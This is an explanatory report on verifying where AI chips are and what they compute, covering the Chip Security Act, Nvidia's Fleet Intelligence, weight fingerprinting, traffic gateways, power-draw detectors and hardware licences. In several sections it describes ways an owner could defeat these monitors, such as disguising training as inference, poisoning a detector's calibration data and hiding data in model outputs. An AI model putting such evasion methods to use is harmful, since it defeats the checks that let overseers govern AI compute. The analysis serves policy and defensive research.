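Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the location bill, gives a different account of feasibility. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he discussed the technical requirements with Nvidia's representatives in private, and they said that of course the company could meet them. Infobae, which relays his account, adds that Foster admits they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account would be weak evidence on its own, because it is one side's recollection of a private conversation and he wants the bill to pass.

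Nvidia's own products support him, though. In December 2025, three months before the industry association objected, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had already demonstrated location software privately. The software, which customers could choose to install, estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. It was to run first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger security features, and Nvidia was looking at ways to support older models.

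The product is now called Fleet Intelligence. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), drawing on the technology site The Register, reports that Nvidia gives each data-centre chip a digital certificate at the factory. The software then collects readings from the running chip, such as power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs them with the certificate, and sends them to a remote server for checking. So the main parts of a ping system, a key in each chip and a timed connection, are already on the market. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* likewise argues that Nvidia would need to change only the chips' built-in software, because the communication hardware is already there.

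At first Nvidia sold Fleet Intelligence as a management tool. It confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that use otherwise remained voluntary and that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data.

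On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia went further and said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool, so that the bureau's auditors could check which chips the providers had and where. It also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips counted in *How to Catch a GPU*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the rule or what happens to customers who don't comply.

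The association's word "unworkable" is therefore hard to defend if it means that the chips cannot report a rough location. "Untested" is fairer, because a manufacturer's demonstration with a willing customer shows only that the software runs. We still don't know whether the reported location would be reliable if the owner had paid a middleman $50 million for the chips and wanted them to appear to be in Malaysia.

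### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill behind this dispute is the Chip Security Act. Eight House members from both parties introduced the House version in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version. The House text, published by Rep. Bill Huizenga's office as *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require that covered chips have location verification mechanisms, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate". CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Senate bill as covering high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation.

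Later drafts are looser. An August 2025 version, offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2025), allows a year instead of 180 days. The requirement applies before a company exports a chip, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country, so it also covers resales. The chip must be "secured by" a mechanism that "permits" location verification, whereas the May text required chips to be "outfitted with" mechanisms that "implement" it.

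The difference matters because of what counts as a mechanism. A July 2025 draft, also posted by the House Rules Committee, lists several options, including pings and a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's approved site. An American-headquartered company can also periodically certify that it can account for all its chips, provided it keeps continuous and secure control of them. A cloud company such as Microsoft could thus presumably comply in its foreign data centres without adding any new function to the chips. BISI's description of the bill as a law about trackers located directly on chips does not fit this definition. Infobae's November 2026 account, which says the text accepts inspections and sworn declarations as well as signals from the chip, does fit it.

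That flexibility addresses part of the industry's complaint, since a company that finds pings unworkable can send auditors instead. It also creates a weakness, because a sworn declaration is only as reliable as the firm that signs it, and the recent smuggling cases suggest that some buyers will sign false ones.

The bill provides for locating chips but not for switching them off. It excludes kill switches and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area, according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports it. Foster plans a separate proposal next year for licences that a chip would have to check before it could operate. Under the present bill, an official who finds a chip in the wrong country would still have to recover it, prosecute someone or stop future sales.

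The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0, and Foster, quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), also says it was unanimous. BISI writes that "the US Congress" approved the bill for a full House vote, but only the committee had voted, and neither chamber had passed the bill on its own.

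The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is now the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress rarely fails to pass. By 11 November the Senate's version of the bill contained the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. On 3 December Congress was still deciding whether to include them in the final text. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%. No law yet required anyone to verify where an exported chip was.

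### Would tracking make the chips less safe?

The most serious technical objection is that a function for reporting location gives attackers another way in. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, argues that it could compromise the systems that depend on the chips, including those of American allies. After Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible back doors in its H20 chip, the company's chief security officer made a similar argument, writing that there was no such thing as a good secret back door, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*.

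The CAIS Action Fund replies that ping software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, not what models it trains or what data it processes. Chip operators already collect more revealing information, such as power use and temperature. Under the bill, companies would prove their chips' locations themselves, without government surveillance. Sites that keep their computers off the internet for security could choose audits instead.

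This is a good answer on privacy, at least for pings alone. Fleet Intelligence gathers much more than a ping, and a customer might reasonably ask who else sees the readings. The answer is less complete on security, because software can have accidental flaws whatever its purpose. Lava found the B300s because their owners had left an Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet, which exposed the models and unique identifiers of more than 12,000 chips worldwide. Lava also found a serious flaw in the tool, which Nvidia has since fixed, that let an outsider crash the monitoring. The tool has nothing to do with location checks, but this is the sort of mistake the critics have in mind, and a compulsory function could spread any such mistake across millions of chips.

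A short, published piece of code that only signs a random number is much easier to audit than a general monitoring package, and the chip's owner could confirm what it sends. Nvidia's objection applies mainly to secret back doors rather than to documented functions that the owner has installed. This may not satisfy a Chinese buyer, who would still have to trust an American company's account of what the rest of the chip does.

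### When the owner is a state

Pings are best suited to catching smugglers. Smugglers need to keep the chips running, usually cannot open one and extract its key, and rely on other people's cables and buildings. If a customer's chips stop responding, Nvidia can refuse the next order. IAPS thinks that pings combined with a central chip registry would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state opponents. But it also says that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate timing methods.

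Under a treaty, the owner would be such an adversary. If the same technique worked on every copy of a chip design, a government's laboratories would need to work out how to extract the keys only once per design. Once they had the keys, correct signatures would no longer show where the chips were. Pings would still return reassuring answers, which would be worse than having no pings because inspectors might relax.

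A government also controls the network. It can lay private lines, or slow all traffic to a region and blame congestion. Landmarks close enough to give tight limits would have to be on its territory, where its own people could reach them. The government can also declare a site too sensitive to connect to the internet, as many would do in good faith. A verifier then has to rely on visits, and the host decides who comes in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observes that even export controls become difficult to enforce once chips and users are inside China, because American leverage there is limited.

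Verifying a treaty also requires a more precise location than enforcing export controls. An export official wants to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, so a thousand kilometres of uncertainty may be tolerable. A treaty partner already knows the chips are in China and wants to know whether they are in the declared hall or an undeclared one 30 km away. At the speed of light, those 30 km add only 0.2 milliseconds to a round trip, which ordinary network variation could easily hide. To distinguish buildings a kilometre apart, the clock would have to be accurate to about 7 millionths of a second, and the time the chip takes to sign would have to be equally predictable.

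A landmark inside the hall would avoid most of the network's delay, but the host would have to admit a foreign device, and the foreign government would have to be sure that nobody had altered or moved it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems keep checking that they are still together. To steal a few servers undetected, a thief would have to take the whole group. A government could move the whole group, or it could leave the declared hall untouched and fill a second one with chips that never joined the scheme.

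The largest gap is chips whose keys the verifier doesn't know, because a ping can't confirm their location. Huawei's chips carry no Nvidia certificate, and the United States could check them only if China agreed to give each one a key and to let foreigners confirm that none had left the factory without one.

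## Can outsiders tell what a data centre is computing?

An inspector walking through a hall of 10,000 H200s will see the same racks, cables and cooling pipes whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a beneficial one and differs at most in the code and data. An observer outside the building learns even less because, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, the distinctive traffic of a training run never leaves the internal network. Testing a country's public AI products would not reveal secret uses either, as Baker and colleagues note.

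A verifier therefore needs evidence from inside the data centre. The most thorough of the proposed methods record traces of the chips' work and later repeat parts of it. Cheaper methods measure electricity use, or restrict the connections between groups of chips so that a large training run would be impractical.

### Fingerprints of the weights

Shavit's scheme relies on chips having to hold a model's current weights in memory while they train it. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of it, and that piece results from everything that has happened in the run so far. The scheme has four steps.

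1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the weights in its memory and computes a hash, a short string that serves as their fingerprint. Anyone who has the copy can compute the hash again, but nobody can feasibly find other data that gives the same hash. The owner keeps the copy. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings, and copies of the whole model at intervals, known as checkpoints.
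3. Inspectors pick chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering, either in the data centre or at a neutral site.
4. For each hash, the owner has to produce the transcript of a run that would have led to those weights. The verifier tests the transcript and then checks whether the run obeyed the rule.

Copying the weights at random times stops an owner from loading harmless ones just before a copy is made. The verifier could use a genuine transcript to learn how much computing the run used and what data went into it, and could also test the finished model. Owners would not hand over such material openly, so the checks would need to protect their secrets.

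*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes checking a training run by retraining short segments of it, since repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, applies the data and settings that the owner claims to have used, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier can also check every segment with tests that need less computing, such as looking for odd jumps in the model's error or in the size of its weight changes.

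*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar idea to companies that pay a provider to adapt and run a model. Its system compares hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the stored records, then repeats small blocks of the computation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. This suits a customer worried about a provider cutting corners, a much milder threat than a rival government.

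Shavit's paper describes a design but leaves several parts of it as open problems. Shavit calls it "plausible" that nobody could construct a false transcript leading to the recorded weights, but does not prove it. Shavit also accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, and the design relies on inspectors to notice the damage afterwards.

### How many chips must inspectors check?

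Suppose that a fraction *f* of the chips carry evidence of a violation and inspectors check *n* chips at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one guilty chip is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips were used to break the rules, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. This formula does not include the size of the stock, so inspectors need about 300 checks whether there are 100,000 chips or 20 million, as long as the share used to break the rules is 1%.

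In the earlier example, 200,000 H100s, or 1% of the world's stock, could reach a treaty's limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 72 days. If a state used that many declared chips for a run well above the limit, 300 checks spread over the whole stock would probably detect it. Even a million checks would miss the run if the chips were undeclared, because the sample would include only declared chips.

The formula also assumes that the verifier chooses the chips, that the owner cannot swap or alter them before the inspection, and that each check recognises a chip used in a violation. If checks recognise only half of those chips, 300 checks give a 78% chance of catching the violation instead of 95%.

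Shavit uses a fuller formula, which accounts for chips that were used in a violation but recorded no fingerprint. If a chip takes a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 5% of chips will have none after 30 days. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days, Shavit's inspectors would need 60 checks a year if the owner had 100,000 chips. They would need about 6,000 if the owner had 10 million, because the same run would use a much smaller share of the chips. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint taken before a run reaches the limit does not prove a violation. A verifier can compensate by setting its own threshold at half the legal one.

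The number of checks needed is manageable. For training runs of about 10^25 FLOP and a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The harder problem is getting every chip to keep a log. AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to tell whether it is training a neural network. Until someone finds a way, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would hold only for the chips that the owner lets the verifier monitor. For rivals, this is a major weakness, because a cheater would run the forbidden training on the exempt chips.

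### Recording the traffic

A verifier could also record what passes through the cables, without needing a logging function on every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway for all the links between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the data going in and out and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner stores the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner delivers the matching data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the work and compare the answers. By the same sampling formula, if 0.1% of the records were misreported, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of revealing it.

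The design has no processor that both sides have to trust. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side gets its own copy of the signal. The owner can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has changed them. The gateway also overwrites spare fields in the messages and evens out their timing, since an owner could hide information in either. When it needs a random number, it combines one from each side so that neither controls the result.

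The gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not stop the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues also find one large leak that they cannot yet close. A language model's output is partly random, and an owner could use that randomness to hide data in ordinary answers. They estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is serving answers at full capacity and that the owner controls all of them.

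Recording traffic between the chips themselves would reveal more about training, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange intermediate results. Baker and colleagues think taps on these links could show a verifier all the code and data that the chips exchange. Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of those taps for later work, and their gateway has not been tested in hardware. In a software simulation, it handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000. Cankaya and colleagues cite dedicated equipment from other researchers that can rewrite messages at that speed, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

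### When the same calculation gives different answers

All these schemes assume that repeating a computation gives the same result, but on AI chips it often doesn't. Computers round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, because it rounds down both times. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101.

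Different types of GPU divide the same work differently, so they add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes how these differences accumulate over the many operations of a training run. Two GPU types can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but give very different individual predictions. Software settings can force repeatable results on one type of GPU, but they don't make an H100's results match those of an older V100.

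A verifier then has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate, and a cheat can try to hide within that tolerance. *DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to make this decision for inference. The provider states which model it ran and with what numerical precision, settings and random seed. The verifier runs the recorded inputs and outputs through the stated model and tests whether harmless rounding could explain the discrepancies, or whether the provider must have used a different model or settings.

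Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested their own version of such checks on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters (individual weights). Cankaya and colleagues report that for a 30-billion-parameter model, with false alarms held to one in 10,000, the method left less than 0.5% of the theoretical room for hidden messages. That is a large reduction, but by their figures the remainder would still add up to 40 megabits a second across 200,000 GPUs.

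The rounding problem seems solvable for inference. Cankaya and colleagues say many systems already reproduce their results bit for bit when the hardware, low-level code and grouping of requests are the same. They add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published code that does this in a large production model, supposedly with little loss of speed. The owner would have to log all three conditions, and the verifier would need matching chips or software that imitates them exactly. Under a treaty between Washington and Beijing, a checking facility would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

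### Power, heat and rhythm

Recomputation can prove a great deal, but it requires records, matching hardware and a cooperative owner, while electrical measurements require less. In each training step, the chips run the model forwards, work backwards through it to calculate how each weight should change, and then update the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, and the update produces a short dip in power. In a large run the chips move through these phases together, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists other possible signs of frontier training, such as the number of chips involved, steady use near their peak, and the pattern of communication between them.

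Researchers tested several versions of this idea in 2026. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of one H200, to avoid relying on the chip's own readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a current probe on one H200, but trained the detector only on permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

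| Experiment | Measurement and scale | Result without disguise | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors, once a second; 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at a time | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current at one GPU; 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | Training detected 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an added rule |
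| Kimpson | Current at one GPU; one model of 168 million parameters, 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of training detected; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9%, but without the disguise that worked best in the two experiments above |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute observations, but at least 87% of runs over a full day |

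The built-in sensors are useful only if nobody falsifies the readings. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a customer who rents chips from an operator who owns them. A cloud company controls the sensors and can use them to check a customer. An owner controls all the software, so a foreign verifier would need hardware that prevents the owner from altering or replacing the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's experiment assumes such hardware is in place. An external probe avoids relying on the owner's sensors, but the verifier has to attach it to the equipment and make sure nobody interferes with it.

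The drop in accuracy in the last column matters most for a treaty. Gargiulo and Kulp found that detectors worked well on unfamiliar models but less well on unfamiliar disguises. Both detectors did worst when a light form of training was mixed into a lot of ordinary inference. A rule that looks for the power dip during an update recovered most of the lost accuracy, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed it after seeing the disguise, and the next disguise may avoid that dip.

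The four ways of disguising training that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced its speed by 28% to 69%, a loss that a government might accept. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could fool many such measurements within its budget, for example by making training 20% slower so that it looks like inference.

Kimpson's approach partly solves this problem, because the verifier doesn't have to foresee specific disguises. To escape detection, forbidden work has to look like the declared work, which is harder than not looking like training. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among periods of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

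But the result depends entirely on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left one kind of declared work out of the recordings, the detector raised alarms almost continuously while the chip did that work, so the verifier would at least have known that something was wrong. When Kimpson instead added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, one form of hidden training became undetectable, and the detector raised no extra alarms on honest work to warn the verifier. Kimpson therefore wants the verifier to watch the recordings being made and to keep testing the monitor with training that closely resembles the permitted work. The experiment covered only one small model, and an operator serving many models would have to supply recordings of every kind of work.

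An alarm from this detector means that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an innocent error. False alarms would also increase with the number of chips. If each of the 10,000 chips in the hall raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. That rate is a poor estimate because it is based on a single alarm, and a sensible verifier would respond only when many chips raised alarms together. Even so, a detector that is 99% accurate on one chip is still far from a usable system for a whole hall.

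One meter for the whole site would avoid many of these alarms. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the meter needed only two readings a second. They tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated their method for long. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that much variation took roughly two to four times as much computing. However, one workload accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power in the simulation. A forbidden run that used a tenth of the hall would presumably stand out much less. The meter detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle would also set it off.

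Heat is probably a less precise signal than electricity, because metal and coolant take time to warm up, which would blur a cycle of about a second. Cameras could confirm that a hall is busy, but these experiments give no reason to think they could tell training from inference.

Power is also a poor guide to how much computing took place, because the energy cost of an operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's A100. They put a ceiling on the hidden work that a power record cannot rule out:

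hidden operations ≤ ((*r*high − *r*low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy) / *r*hidden

Here *r*high and *r*low are the highest and lowest plausible amounts of energy that a declared operation uses, and *r*hidden is the lowest amount that a hidden one uses. Declared 16-bit operations used from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, and a hidden 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51. If the owner does the declared work with as little energy as possible while the verifier has to allow for the highest amount, the difference is enough to run about two hidden operations for every declared one.

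The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's time. Because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the remaining 58% could in theory fit hidden work equal to at most 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The researchers constructed a schedule that could hide at least 0.41 times the capacity, which is far too much for a treaty. If the verifier could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions, and the agreement restricted the owner's other choices, the theoretical maximum would fall to 0.059 times the capacity, or about 590 chips' worth in a hall of 10,000. The calculation assumes that the declared work ran, which cannot be confirmed with a power meter, so a meter would be much more useful alongside recomputation than as a replacement for it.

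### Narrow links between groups of chips

A verifier may not need to recognise training if the connections between chips are too slow to allow it. Chips training one model together must constantly share updates, whereas a group of chips answering questions mostly receives and sends text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups, or "pods", with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them. The owner could then show that no pod was taking part in a large training run, without revealing what the pods were computing.

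Suppose each pod has 64 H100s and a one-gigabit-per-second link. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the pods had to exchange an update of that size at every training step, each exchange would take about four and a half hours instead of a second or so. Inference would be largely unaffected. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, with about 200 bytes of packaging for each token, so the whole pod would send only 0.2 gigabits a second. A pod could still train a model by itself, but at 40% of peak speed it would take more than 600 years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

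Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective methods if governments need verification soon. It uses existing technology, requires little access to the owner's work, and is harder to fake than a power pattern. Ordinary network equipment outside the chips can enforce the limit. Inspectors would have to confirm that no other cables or radio links connected the pods, which is a more familiar job than interpreting the current a GPU draws.

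This method is vulnerable because developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, such as compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. A verifier could lower the limit in response, but in this example only about fivefold before it interfered with ordinary service. If new training methods cut communication by more than that, the pods would no longer separate training from inference.

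### Training that consists largely of inference

Reinforcement learning makes training hard to distinguish from inference, even when nobody intends to cheat. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference and can take up most of the computing. A chip used only for this step will look like one serving customers, both to a current probe and to a detector that looks for weight updates.

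Slow links between pods also help less here. The pods that produce attempts need new weights only occasionally, and the link in the example could deliver a complete set every four and a half hours. That would be too slow for some training methods but perhaps not for all. The weights still have to be updated on chips with fast connections, so a verifier could concentrate on those chips, but most of the computing behind the model would happen elsewhere.

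One response is to stop treating inference as harmless. Shavit notes that chips could also take fingerprints of the weights during inference. Recorded traffic could show whether the answers went to customers or back into training, if the verifier could follow them after they left the pod. A treaty could also count the computing used to generate training material towards a model's total. Baker and colleagues call either development or deployment large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips over several months. Under such a rule, inspectors would check both, so a developer would gain little by presenting training as inference.

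Spreading a training run over many sites affects some methods much more than others. Random sampling does not depend on where the chips are, as long as all of them are on the register. But if several companies each contribute a few chips, an inspector who samples only one company may well miss the run. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling the world's whole stock of chips, which takes many more checks and is probably feasible only for the largest runs. Site meters are more vulnerable, because a run can be a small part of the load at each site. Cloud companies face a similar problem with customers who split a run between providers to stay below a reporting threshold. Rahman and Tajdari point out that adding the pieces together works only if each provider can recognise training on its own machines.

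### A fixed limit gets weaker

Even perfect monitoring of a FLOP limit would gradually lose value as algorithms improve. From October 2023 to January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, developers could match the capability of a 10^26 run three years later with about 4 × 10^24 operations, without having to report it under such a threshold.

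Verifiers can lower the limit to keep up, but smaller runs are harder to find by sampling. The table assumes a stock of 20 million H100s, a 72-day run, and a verifier that wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of the chips used in the run.

| Years after signature | FLOP for the same capability | Chips needed | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 200,000 | 300 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 67,000 | 900 |
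| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 22,000 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 7,400 | 8,100 |

Even 8,100 checks would be manageable. But if the stock also kept doubling every nine months, the number would be closer to 130,000 every 72 days. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, that would take about 660 inspectors, more than twice as many as the nuclear agency had in 2021.

Lower limits would also cover more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Baker and colleagues warn that rules on small-scale computing could intrude on less powerful clusters and even consumer hardware, and that methods based on sampling and approximation may fail to distinguish small violations from noise. Shavit's scheme cannot reliably detect runs small enough to be carried out on consumer chips and old chips that lack logging functions.

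Shavit replies that the most worrying runs may be those near the frontier, which will stay large and so be easy to find. Whether that is enough depends on the treaty's purpose. If two governments mainly fear that the other will pull ahead, it makes sense to watch only the largest runs. If they fear a particular ability, such as designing a weapon, the danger remains when smaller runs can produce that ability. A rule could then refer to how the finished model performs on agreed tests. Shavit's transcripts would allow inspectors to check this, but only for runs large enough for them to notice.

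A treaty could instead limit the total computing a country uses for AI, whatever the purpose. That would avoid the dispute over what counts as training, and verifiers could check compliance mainly by counting chips. But unlike a limit on training runs, it would also restrict ordinary AI services. Better algorithms would still let a country do more each year with the same amount of computing.

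## Could chips enforce a limit against their owner?

Counting, pinging and sampling give inspectors evidence of a violation, and governments then have to decide how to respond. Some researchers want the chip itself to block forbidden work. If manufacturers built this function into every new chip, it would also limit chips that inspectors never find. The proposals range from a simple expiry date to a second processor that supervises everything the chip does.

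### Licences that expire

An operating licence works much like a software subscription. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had a current licence and up-to-date firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Researchers often call this offline licensing, because the chip does not need an internet connection.

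1. A regulator or the manufacturer writes a licence for one chip, with an expiry date, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip.
3. The security module checks the signature, the chip's identity and the date.
4. When the licence runs out, the module stops the chip until the owner loads a new one.

The module checks only the licence and a clock, not the workload, so it cannot enforce a limit on training by itself. But it can help enforce rules that people check in other ways. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that a regulator could renew licences only after auditors had seen evidence that the owner was keeping the rules. CNAS also proposes withholding licences from owners who bought chips in breach of an export agreement. For example, Nvidia could have let licences lapse on the processors it failed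 to find at Megaspeed's sites.

Shorter licences give tighter control, but they also make it more likely that a late renewal will stop legitimate work. In the earlier example, 200,000 H100s needed 72 days to reach a treaty limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A state that broke the treaty the day after renewing a 90-day licence could finish the run before the licence expired. With a 30-day licence, it would get about 40% of the way.

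*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Some existing chips might support it within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. Its weakness is that a physical attack may need to defeat only one check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across future chips, each checking for authorisation separately.

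### Limits on which chips can work together

A working paper from RAND, an American research institute, proposed a different restriction in January 2024. Each chip would belong to a "fixed set" whose members could exchange data at full speed, while connections to chips outside the set would be slow or impossible. This resembles the pods in the previous section, except that the chips themselves, rather than the network equipment around them, would enforce the boundary.

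Encryption is one way to enforce a limit against a chip's owner. Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol in which the owner first declares which chips will send data to which others. A processor beside each chip looks up the approved recipients, creates an encryption key and sends the key only to them. Other chips may receive the data but cannot read it. The processor has to track where data is going and perhaps how much, but it does not have to analyze the workload.

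Whoever keeps the list of approved chips, which would typically be the manufacturer, then has control. For an agreement between several countries, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare the lists.

The encryption is affordable. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations for each byte, and the fast links of an H100 carry 900 billion bytes a second. The chip can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so the share of its capacity that encryption would use is

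900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

Dedicated circuits might do it more cheaply.

A fixed set of chips suits a rule that limits the size of training runs. A set of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about 40 years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it could still serve many customers. This protection weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, after three years the same set could train an equally capable model in about 18 months.

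For export controls, fixed sets could stop a buyer from assembling a large cluster out of small purchases. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an exception in American rules that let firms in many countries buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, with no limit per country. A smuggler can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. Twenty such companies could have bought 34,000 chips a year, but if those chips had been fixed in sets of 1,700, they would have been much less useful for a single training run.

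### A supervisor beside every chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are the most ambitious of these designs. The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. And decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

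ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned a fuller account, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). The design puts the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and the outside world. It can read all data and instructions going in or out, along with some of what happens inside the chip.

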